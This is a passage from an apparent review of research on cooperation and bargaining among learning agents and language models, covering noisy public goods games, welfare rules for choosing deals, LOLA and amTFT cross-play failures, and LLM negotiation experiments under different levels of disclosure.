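*The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021) studied noisy punishment among 320 people in groups of four. In each of 20 scored rounds (f = 2), a player could contribute up to 10 coins and then pay to reduce the others' payoffs. In the control groups, the target lost 3 coins for each coin spent on punishment. In the other groups, the loss varied at random between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6 coins, always with an average of 3.

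| | No noise | Most noise (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Players who contributed 8 coins or more | 62% | 31% |
| Chance of punishing somebody | 35% | 53% |
| Coins spent on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Of these, spent on people who had contributed more than the punisher | 0.42 | 0.93 |

With noise, many players hedged by contributing about half their coins, and players overall spent more than twice as much on punishing people who had contributed more than they had. Punishment was equally strong on average, so a player who cared only about expected payoffs would have had no reason to change. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this "antisocial" punishment accounts for the link between noise and lower contributions, but the evidence is correlational because the experiment didn't vary antisocial punishment separately.

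Each coin spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so punishment cost the average player about 7.8 coins per round without noise and 11.2 with the most noise. That increase accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in payoffs, and lower contributions account for the rest. Even the control groups, which played without noise, earned only 10.1 coins per round, compared with the 10 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

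### Uncertainty as a training method

Uncertainty can also make agents more cooperative, if they train with it and can respond to what their partners do. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared rewards to a different degree in every episode. Each agent got only a noisy reading of who shared with whom and a measure of how unreliable that reading was, so one agent could know much more about the relationship than the other. Baker then tested the agents in the original game, without sharing or uncertainty.

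The basic game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −2 for a lone cooperator. It is equivalent to a two-player public goods game with 6 coins each and f = 4/3. A cooperator gives up 2 points and its partner gains 4, so an agent does better by cooperating once the partner's payoff makes up more than a third of its own reward. An agent that can't tell how much it shares with its partner has good reason to watch what the partner does, since the partner may know more.

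Agents trained without sharing rewards learned to defect, even though each episode continued with a probability of 0.9 after every round, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Baker's agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when training involved more uncertainty. They also defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates, so their cooperation depended on the other player's behavior. This reciprocity never emerged when agents trained without noise in teams that shared rewards equally.

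The agents also reciprocated on behalf of others. In a three-player version, an agent watched the other two play, then played one of them for the first time in the last round. The agent usually cooperated if that player had been cooperating and defected if the player had been defecting. It was far from perfect at telling a former partner from a constant defector.

Baker found that, besides noise, unequal information and practice against earlier versions of the agents were both crucial to the effect. In some tests, one extra defection in ten rounds was enough to call an agent reciprocal, which is a lenient standard. Still, the agents knew during the test that they shared no rewards, so misjudged payoffs don't explain their cooperation. They had learned to respond to a partner's behaviour, which Orzan and colleagues' agents could do only through reputation.

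### Language models

A limited search covering 2025 and 2026 found no tests of language models in public goods games with noisy returns. Recent experiments state a fixed multiplier in the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 for groups of three. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses 5.0 for groups of ten. All four multipliers are in the mixed-motive range.

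Models may treat even a known return as a gamble. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two players have 100 dollars each and the multiplier is 1.3. In one response, the model contributes 50 dollars because a large contribution would be risky if the other player gives little, but the multiplier is worth exploiting. If the two players share the pot equally, each contributed dollar returns 65 cents to its owner whatever the other player does, so the 35-cent loss is certain and hedging can't reduce the risk.

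A test with real noise could use the same benchmark as for the deep Q-learners. The prompt would give the range of f, a noisy reading of it and the typical size of the error. A selfish model should then contribute only when the reading is above the cut-off. The experimenters would have to draw a new f every round, because a model that can see past payoffs could otherwise work out the true value after the first contribution.

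## Bargaining when the possible deals favour different sides

Cooperation can fail without free-riding. In a bargaining problem, two well-meaning agents can end up with nothing, even when both know every payoff, because they disagree about what a good deal is.

### Why symmetry helps

Here, a two-player game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). The version of Bach or Stravinsky with deals worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) is symmetric, so for any argument X gives for Bach, Y can give an equally good one for Stravinsky. The players can choose between the deals by tossing a coin that both can see. If it picks Bach, neither gains by going to Stravinsky alone, so following the coin is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a correlated equilibrium because a shared signal links the players' choices.

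Stastny and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that every impartial welfare function (one whose score stays the same when the players are swapped) recommends the coin. The payoffs add up to 5 with or without the coin, so a function that depends only on the total allows the coin but doesn't require it. Still, all the usual welfare functions allow it, which is enough for an agreement.

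In the asymmetric version, with (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the players can't reach (1, 4), so the argument from symmetry no longer applies. They could still toss a coin, which would give them (3, 1.5) on average. But someone who cares about the total can object that this is half a point less than Bach gives, and someone who cares about the worse-off player can object that Y gets 1.5 instead of the 2 from Stravinsky.

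### Four rules for choosing a deal

A player's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, which is 0 here. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a deal:

- The utilitarian rule picks the largest sum of payoffs.
- The egalitarian rule picks the Pareto-optimal deal that is best for whoever gains least.
- The Nash rule, from 1950, picks the largest product of the two gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, from 1975, picks the Pareto-optimal deal at which both players get the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

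| | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller gain | Product | Fraction of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100%, 50% |
| Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50%, 100% |
| Even lottery | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75%, 75% |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. If the players go to Bach with probability p and Stravinsky otherwise, X gets 2 + 2p on average and Y gets 2 − p. The product of these payoffs is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is 4 if they always go to Bach or always go to Stravinsky, and peaks at 4.5 when p is one half. The Nash rule therefore selects a 50/50 lottery, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

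Those two rules agree here because dividing each player's payoffs by its payoff from its best deal turns the game into (1, 0.5) against (0.5, 1), which is symmetric. The game is asymmetric only if a point for X is worth the same as a point for Y. Anyone who denies that their points can be compared therefore has no reason to reject the coin flip.

### What separates the rules

The units in which each player's payoffs are written can change what the other two rules pick, but not what the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick. If Y's payoffs are tripled, the deals become (4, 3) and (2, 6). The sum is now higher for Stravinsky, 8 to 7, and the smaller payoff is higher for Bach, 3 to 2, so both rules reverse their choices. With lotteries, the egalitarian rule picks Bach with probability 4/5, which gives each player an expected payoff of 3.6. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still pick the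 even lottery.

Another property is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a deal nobody chooses shouldn't affect the result. Suppose the players get a third option worth (5, 0). The Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (3.33, 1.33) because X's gain is now measured against a best of 5. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains that this is the only one of Nash's axioms that Kalai–Smorodinsky violates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) wrongly states that it violates invariance to units instead.

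Resource monotonicity requires that nobody loses when a deal improves. Suppose Bach improves from (4, 1) to (8, 1), leaving Y's payoff from that deal unchanged. The Nash rule then gives X 7 and Y about 1.17, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 5.6 and 1.4. Y got 1.5 before the change, so it loses under both rules. Its larger loss under the Nash rule fits *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), which describes that rule as reacting more strongly to one side's advantage.

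Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is resource monotonic, but Y's loss in this example contradicts that under their own definition. The rule guarantees only that a player doesn't lose when the set of deals expands in that player's favour. The utilitarian rule isn't resource monotonic either. If Stravinsky's payoffs rise from (2, 2) to (2, 4), Stravinsky has the highest total, so the rule picks it and X's payoff drops from 4 to 2. The egalitarian rule meets this standard whenever the original deal gives both players equal gains, because expanding the set of deals can't lower the smaller gain.

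| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores units | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ignores deals it doesn't pick | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nobody loses when a deal improves | no | yes, from equal gains | no | no |

No rule has all three properties, and economists are still proposing new ones. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for a "relative utilitarian" rule, which rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. In the game above, every lottery between the two deals scores 1.5, so this rule doesn't favour any of them. The equal-loss rule, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) lists among the alternatives, requires both players to fall short of their best deal by the same amount, which here means choosing Bach two times in three.

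Some arguments for particular rules don't depend on axioms. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the split approaches the one given by the Nash rule as the players become more patient. With both discount factors at 0.99, for example, Alice gets 50.3 per cent. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Researchers also use the Nash product to score price bargaining, as in *From Chats to Markets* (2026).

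### How reasonable agents end up with nothing

Suppose one company trains X to follow the utilitarian rule and another trains Y to follow the egalitarian rule. X goes to Bach and Y goes to Stravinsky, so both get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Both rules are defensible, and each agent would have reached a good deal with a copy of itself.

The agents in this example would still fail to coordinate if they swapped rules. X would go to Stravinsky to help the worse-off player, Y would go to Bach to maximise the total, and both would get nothing despite giving up their favourite. The failure therefore doesn't require selfishness, though it could look selfish in the original example because each rule happens to suit the agent that follows it.

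Some deals are hard to defend under any rule. Stastny and colleagues give the example of (1, 11) when (15, 10) is also possible. Choosing (1, 11) lowers the total and gives the worse-off player less, so Y would be greedy to hold out for it. Welfare functions can rule out such demands, but they don't settle the dispute between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

Agents can also fail to coordinate without following any welfare function. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated players of the same type played Battle of the Sexes. Each learned to stick to its own preferred option, so both earned nothing.

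### LOLA

Stastny and colleagues tested whether normative disagreement arises in practice, using two methods already known to produce cooperation. The first is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues designed for pairs of agents that learn at the same time (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2017).

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ_X be the parameters that determine X's behaviour, and let V_X be the total discounted reward that X can expect given both players' parameters. X repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises V_X:

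θ_X ← θ_X + α · ∇_X V_X

Here α is the step size, and ∇_X measures the effect of small changes in X's parameters. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners usually end up defecting.

A LOLA agent assumes that Y is about to take a step of this kind, and it maximises its reward after that step. If η is the assumed size of Y's step, the update becomes

θ_X ← θ_X + α · ∇_X V_X + α · η · (∇_Y V_X)ᵀ · ∇_X ∇_Y V_Y

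The new term is the product of two factors. The first, ∇_Y V_X, measures how changes in Y's behaviour affect X's reward. The second, ∇_X ∇_Y V_Y, measures how changes in X's behaviour affect the direction in which Y learns. Suppose X becomes a little more likely to defect after Y has defected. Y then gets less reward from defecting, so Y's next step moves towards cooperating, which benefits X. The new term therefore reinforces retaliation by X, and for the same reason it reinforces returning cooperation.

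In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Pairs of ordinary learners earned about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection.

*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors to LOLA that correct this or make training more stable. But a better model of how the partner learns doesn't determine which of two good deals to aim for. The LOLA update doesn't use a welfare function, so the deal that a pair learns can depend on where its training started.

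### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

The second method does have an explicit goal for the group. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, wanted a version of tit-for-tat for games such as Coins, where no single move amounts to cooperating or defecting. Their agent, amTFT for short, works as follows:

1. Before the game, train two policies in self-play. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the other policy is selfish.
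2. Start the game with the cooperative policy.
3. After each of the partner's moves, estimate how much more the partner will earn from it than from the cooperative move. Add this amount, the "debit", to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for k steps, with k just large enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. Then return to cooperating.

In the public goods game with f = 1.5, one round of punishment is enough to deter a patient partner, because the partner loses 2 coins to it and gains only 1 by free-riding.

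Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed there is only one way to divide the gains from cooperation. They recognised that agents might otherwise have to agree on a division and left that problem for later work. They also noted that a designer could replace the sum in step 1 with another goal.

Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of the players' rewards and others on an inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards. They also changed the punishment so that the agent minimises its partner's reward instead of playing selfishly.

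### Four games and a score

The researchers used four games. Two have a single obvious form of cooperation, and two are asymmetric bargaining problems:

| Game | Does defecting pay? | Do the deals favour different sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game (Coins) | yes | no |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

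In the last game, which is new, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The agents get the highest total payoff by always collecting Cooperation coins, but one of them then benefits more. Under an inequity-averse welfare function, the other agent could occasionally take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

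To compare the games, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that didn't take sides between welfare functions. For each function w, they measure how far a pair gets from failure (0) to the best possible value of w (1), and they keep the highest result:

score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best outcome) − w(failure)]

If the two functions are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, and (0, 0) scores 0. The even lottery scores 0.9, although it ranks higher than either deal under the Nash rule. The score therefore measures whether two agents agreed on a reasonable deal, but not whether that deal was fair.

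### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, each agent plays the partner it trained with. Almost any method that can learn to cooperate looks good in this test, because the pair developed its conventions together. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which is closer to what happens when two companies deploy their own systems.

Agents generally still cooperated in cross-play in the Coin Game, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both bargaining games, cross-play scores dropped slightly when the agents had trained on the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained on different ones.

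amTFT's sharp drop in Bach or Stravinsky follows almost directly from its design. One agent learns to go to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. A partner at the wrong concert earns nothing, so its debit never rises. The agent therefore doesn't count the mismatch as defection and can't respond to it.

The LOLA result is more informative because nobody gave those agents a welfare function. Separate runs still settled on different Pareto-optimal deals, and agents from those runs failed to cooperate when paired. LOLA provides little evidence in the bargaining Coin Game, because nearly all its runs learned egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and pairing agents from these runs with agents from the others caused little extra failure.

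The amTFT agents did fail in that game, depending on which rule each agent followed. The table gives their cross-play scores and those of agents that accept both welfare functions, which is the remedy Stastny and colleagues propose.

| First player accepts | Second: sum | Second: inequity-averse | Second: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
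| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is 0.12 when the first player is utilitarian (its welfare function is the sum of payoffs) and the second is inequity-averse. When the welfare functions are swapped, the score is 0.92, which is higher than when both players are utilitarian. The first player is presumably the one who benefits more from Cooperation coins. If it is utilitarian, it treats every Disagreement coin its partner takes as defection and punishes it. An inequity-averse first player would let its partner take some of these coins, but a utilitarian partner doesn't try to take them. Different welfare functions therefore caused a breakdown only when the second player tried to take more Disagreement coins than the first would allow.

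These 2021 experiments used small neural networks in two-player games. They show that methods that solve social dilemmas can fail at bargaining, but they don't measure how often today's systems would fail.

### Checking for disagreement before punishing

The remedy is an agent with a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with any function in the set. If its partner's behaviour doesn't fit that function but does fit another in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that looks like defection under every function in the set. Stastny and colleagues call such an agent norm-adaptive, because it can follow different norms in different circumstances.

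Suppose two agents playing Bach or Stravinsky both accept the sum and the smaller payoff as goals. They match in the first round with probability one half. After each mismatch, both pick again with the same chance of matching. If they notice every mismatch at once, they waste one round on average. Over a 20-round episode, they therefore get 95 per cent of the even lottery's payoffs, or about 2.85 for X and 1.43 for Y. This rough calculation fits the researchers' finding that such pairs come close to the best attainable outcomes. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of accepted welfare functions did not overlap.

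In the bargaining Coin Game, most of the loss in score was avoided even when only one agent accepted both functions. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when that agent was the second player, and to 0.91 when it was the first.

### Flexibility invites exploitation

Now let X accept both rules while Y insists on the smaller payoff. X tries the alternatives until they match, which can happen only at Stravinsky. Y gets 2, more than the 1.5 it would average if it were flexible too. If the short search is left out of the count, the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky are:

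| | Y accepts both | Y insists on the smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| X insists on the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

X does better by insisting if Y is flexible, and by being flexible if Y insists. The same holds for Y. This is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither gives way. The companies that design the agents therefore face a bargaining problem themselves.

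In the table, X loses a point on average by becoming flexible when Y is already flexible. This contradicts Stastny and colleagues' claim that accepting more welfare functions never makes either side worse off, though the claim holds when the alternative is a breakdown.

The researchers prove that, beyond a certain point, even a cleverer agent can't cooperate with everyone and still be impossible to exploit. Suppose X plays its part in an equilibrium worth 4 to X and 1 to Y, while Y plays its part in one worth 2 to each. X can't get more than 2, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from the second equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Y can't get more than 1. The pair therefore gets at most (2, 1), even if the agents can talk. An agent that does better than this against partners playing the other equilibrium is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can exploit its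 flexibility.

Even (2, 1) would be a large improvement on (0, 0). *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how agents could guarantee this much if they can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. Each insists on the time its own user prefers, so the users never meet, although both would prefer a third time to not meeting.

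In their scheme, each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would produce an inefficient outcome, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both players the least that each could get in any efficient deal. With deals worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), that guarantee is (2, 1). The programs could produce it with a lottery that gives Bach, Stravinsky and no concert a one-third chance each. X risks nothing by accepting this lottery, because Y gets no more from it than from Bach, X's favourite deal, and so has no new reason to refuse Bach. Anything better for Y might tempt Y to refuse.

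The guarantee is modest, since the even lottery would give both players 50% more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that they can't guarantee more in general. They also assume that programs can read each other exactly and that no player expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The trade-off remains, but players can in principle avoid its worst consequence.

Another approach is to limit the harm when bargaining fails. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a substitute goal, such as preventing money from being burned. If an agent cares about this as much as about harm to its owner, an opponent can threaten to burn its own money instead of spending it to hurt the owner. Fine-tuning and scaffolding (extra program code around the model) were more reliable than prompting at making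 agents respond to both threats in the same way.

### The assumption that both sides know the payoffs

All the learning agents in the 2021 experiments knew their partner's rewards. The exact form of LOLA needs them during training to predict how the partner will learn, and amTFT also needs them during play to calculate the debit. An agent that doesn't know its partner's rewards can't easily tell whether the partner is defecting or following a different welfare function.

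Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, because people have reasons to misstate their preferences. The effect of such a lie depends on the rule. Y can make a utilitarian X switch from Bach to Stravinsky by claiming that its own payoffs are three times their true size. The same claim has no effect if X uses the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, though Y could still mislead X by lying about how it ranks the deals or how well it would do without one.

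### Language models and competing norms

Recent tests of language models mostly use symmetric deals, which leave little room for normative disagreement. Affonso uses deals of (10, 7) and (7, 10), and also swaps the labels to check whether models prefer one label. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that pairs models from different developers on deals like (4, 1) and (2, 2).

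Results vary even when the deals are symmetric. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* uses a scale where 0 is the Nash benchmark and 1 is the best joint outcome. Copies of GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, but at least 0.86 in the four other types of game. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models coordinated better as the rounds went on, but coordination dropped sharply when the prompt gave agents a "selfish" personality.

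Models from different developers may hold different norms. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) had groups of language-model agents deliberate about principles of distributive justice. The agents converged on one principle and agreed more closely than groups of people do. But their choice of principle changed with the model family, and agents working in Spanish kept more varied views than those working in English or Mandarin. So similar agents may agree among themselves and still disagree with agents from another group. The study measured only stated principles, which a model might not follow when its own payoff is at stake.

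A review of 15 studies, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), concludes that language models are consistently "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. That description covers very different behaviour. GPT-3.5 was fairer than people when dividing money. In another study, models came closer to the selfish equilibrium of the ultimatum game as their reasoning ability rose. Two agents, one with each tendency, could easily disagree about a split.

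Two agents may not need to share a theory of fairness if the same option stands out to both. Such an option is called a focal point, like 100 when two people must name the same number. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the players had to match without talking. The models often matched as well as people did, and models from the same family matched even better. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option on the list, which doesn't help players match when each sees the list in a different order.

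Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players sit at a board with disks on it, and each assigns every disk to one of them. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. Otherwise, each loses points equal to 20 per cent of it. Giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious solution, or focal point. The researchers matched two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model against choices that students had made earlier. With the smaller model, the students averaged 18.8 points and the model 28.5. With the larger model, better coordination raised the students' average to 32.0, while the model's stayed at 28.5. When the researchers prompted the larger model to be greedy, both sides earned slightly less.

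Exchanging offers also makes a breakdown less likely. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave language models fair, greedy or selfless beliefs and had them play ultimatum games that could last several turns. Two fair agents always reached a deal, and two greedy ones did in 93.7 per cent of games. Agents in Bach or Stravinsky choose simultaneously and can't make proposals, so their failure rate in cross-play probably overstates how often agents that can negotiate would end up with nothing.

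## Bargaining when each side's payoffs are private

Agents that know each other's payoffs can still disagree about which deal is fair. When payoffs are private, they may also fail to discover that a good deal exists. For example, a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay may hold out for too much and lose a sale that would have benefited both.

### Why good deals fall through

In the haggling game, the item is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c. A trade at price p gives the buyer v − p and the seller p − c, or v − c in total. Each player knows only its own reservation price, which is v for the buyer and c for the seller.

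In 1983, the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a one-round version of this game. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between them, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose v and c can each be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and both players know this. (The figures for this example are new calculations.)

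Suppose a buyer with v = 60 faces a seller that asks for exactly its cost. If the buyer bids 60, they trade 60 per cent of the time at an average price of 45, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.6 · 15 = 9. If it bids 40, they trade only 40 per cent of the time, but at an average price of 30, so its expected gain is 0.4 · 30 = 12. The buyer therefore does better by bidding below its value, although it risks losing a trade that would have benefited both sides. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than its cost.

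When each player allows for the other's exaggeration, the best-known equilibrium is

bid = (2/3) · v + 25/3

ask = (2/3) · c + 25

With v = 60 and c = 40, the bid is 48.3 and the ask is 51.7, so the players miss a joint gain of 20. The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 25, a quarter of the range. About 44 per cent of mutually beneficial deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the players still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

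### Why better rules can't fully solve the problem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the rules of trade can't remove this loss completely. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) list the theorem's three conditions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*: no player expects to lose by taking part, each has a reason to report its payoff honestly, and the rules don't require outside money. No rules that meet all three can guarantee a trade whenever v is above c. The theorem applies when the possible values and costs overlap, so the players can't be sure in advance that there is anything to gain from trading.

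A scheme can remove the incentive to lie if an outsider subsidizes the trade. In one such scheme, the buyer pays the cost the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Each player's report affects whether the trade happens but not the price that player pays or receives, so neither can gain by lying. With v = 60 and c = 40, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so someone else has to supply the missing 20. The theorem shows that no other scheme can achieve the same result without sometimes needing such a subsidy.

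### When players misjudge their own payoffs

An agent may also misjudge its own payoff, perhaps because it has only an estimate of what the item is worth to the owner it represents. The error doesn't change the true payoffs, just as misreading the multiplier in a public goods game doesn't change them.

Suppose both players honestly report their estimates, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between the two estimates then has an error with a standard deviation of about 14. The table gives results from a new calculation that assumes the players trade at the price halfway between their estimates whenever the buyer's is higher.

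| True gain, v − c | Deal looks impossible | Trades that leave one side worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 48% |
| 20 | 8% | 16% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

When the true gain is 10, noise blocks about a quarter of the good deals, and in almost half of the trades that take place, the price is above v or below c. A deal with a true loss of 10 looks profitable 24 per cent of the time. These mistakes occur even though both players are honest, and they almost disappear when the true gain is 40. None of the experiments below adds errors of this kind.

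### Three levels of disclosure

If private information blocks good deals, telling agents more about each other should help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Two copies of the same model played buyer and seller, each told to maximise its own gain. The researchers drew values and costs between 20 and 100 and kept 15 pairs in which the buyer's value, v, was above the seller's cost, c. Each pair was used twice, once with the seller making the first offer and once with the buyer.

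The agents took turns proposing prices for at most two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. Each agent always knew its own limit price and the range of the other's. At the "least" level of disclosure, they learned nothing more. At the "coarse" level, they also learned whether the buyer's limit (v) was above the seller's (c), and at the "full" level, they learned each other's exact limit.

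The researchers scored each negotiation by

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

which is the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1. A 75/25 split scores 0.75, a 95/5 split scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0.

With six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher at the full level than at the coarse level. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

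Grok 4.7's score fell because one side took most of the gain in the deals its copies made at the full level. The copies agreed in every negotiation at that level, up from 80 per cent at the coarse level, but the average score of their deals dropped from 0.89 to 0.17. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern with four messages. Its agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 per cent, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

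The side that made the first offer usually benefited. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7 per cent of the gain when they started and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did, even with six messages and full disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues describe this as a first-mover advantage, but every message limit in the experiment was an even number, so the player who started could also make the last possible offer. Making the last offer may matter more, because delay did not reduce either side's payoff and a selfish player facing a final offer should accept any gain, as in the ultimatum game. A limit of five or seven messages would separate the two explanations.

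GPT-5.1's behaviour suggests that the last offer mattered. With full disclosure, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those it demanded more than in its previous proposal. With coarse disclosure, only 5 negotiations reached a final offer, and GPT-5.1 raised its demand in 2 of them. A player can ask for almost everything in a final offer if it knows the other's limit, but otherwise it has to leave some margin.

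An agent can therefore score low without bargaining badly. The score rewards equal splits, which the agents were not asked to seek. They were told to maximise their own gains, and Grok 4.7 came close to what theory predicts for selfish players.

Information helped most when there was little to divide. A further test paired four different models in all six combinations. When v − c was 15 or less, full disclosure raised the score of every combination, by between 8 and 78 points out of 100. When v − c was above 35, it lowered the scores of the three combinations that included GPT-5.1 by between 13 and 28 points. Exact figures make a small gain easier to find, but a large gain is easy to find without them and gives each side more to fight over.

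Each model played only 30 negotiations per condition, once each, so a change like GPT-6 Sol's could be partly due to chance. Grok 4.7's fall is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### When bigger demands lose the deal

In the bargaining game, a player can accept a poor offer, so a greedy demand often leads to a lopsided deal instead of a breakdown. Erdogan and colleagues also ran a double auction, where a greedy demand can prevent the trade. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price, which they can't revise. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

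Here the coarse level revealed only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while the full level revealed every value and cost. Full disclosure lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's agents got 94.6 per cent of the possible gains with coarse disclosure and 64.1 per cent with full disclosure, and Grok 4.7's agents got 97.4 and 62.1 per cent. The pairs could have produced over 99 per cent of the gains if they had all traded, so the losses came from pairs that didn't trade rather than from poor matching.

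Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a value of 70 know both figures. The seller asks for 60 and the buyer bids 40. Either price would have benefited both, but the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade. With full information, a single pair is in effect playing the Nash demand game, where two players get nothing if their claims add up to more than is available. An agent that knows only the rankings can't tell how far it can push, so it has more reason to stay close to its own limit. The experiment's results fit this explanation. With exact figures, sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Most of the lost trades would have produced large gains.

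Exact figures were more useful when the agents first had to work out what to trade. In a third game, two agents exchanged several kinds of resources that they valued differently. With two kinds, GPT-6 Sol's agents got 97.7 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only the other side's ranking, and 90.8 per cent when they knew its exact values. For Claude Sonnet 5's agents, exact values raised the share from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds there were far more possible exchanges, and exact values raised the gains for nine of the ten models.

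### When only one side knows

Disclosure can also be one-sided. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Each model played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own.

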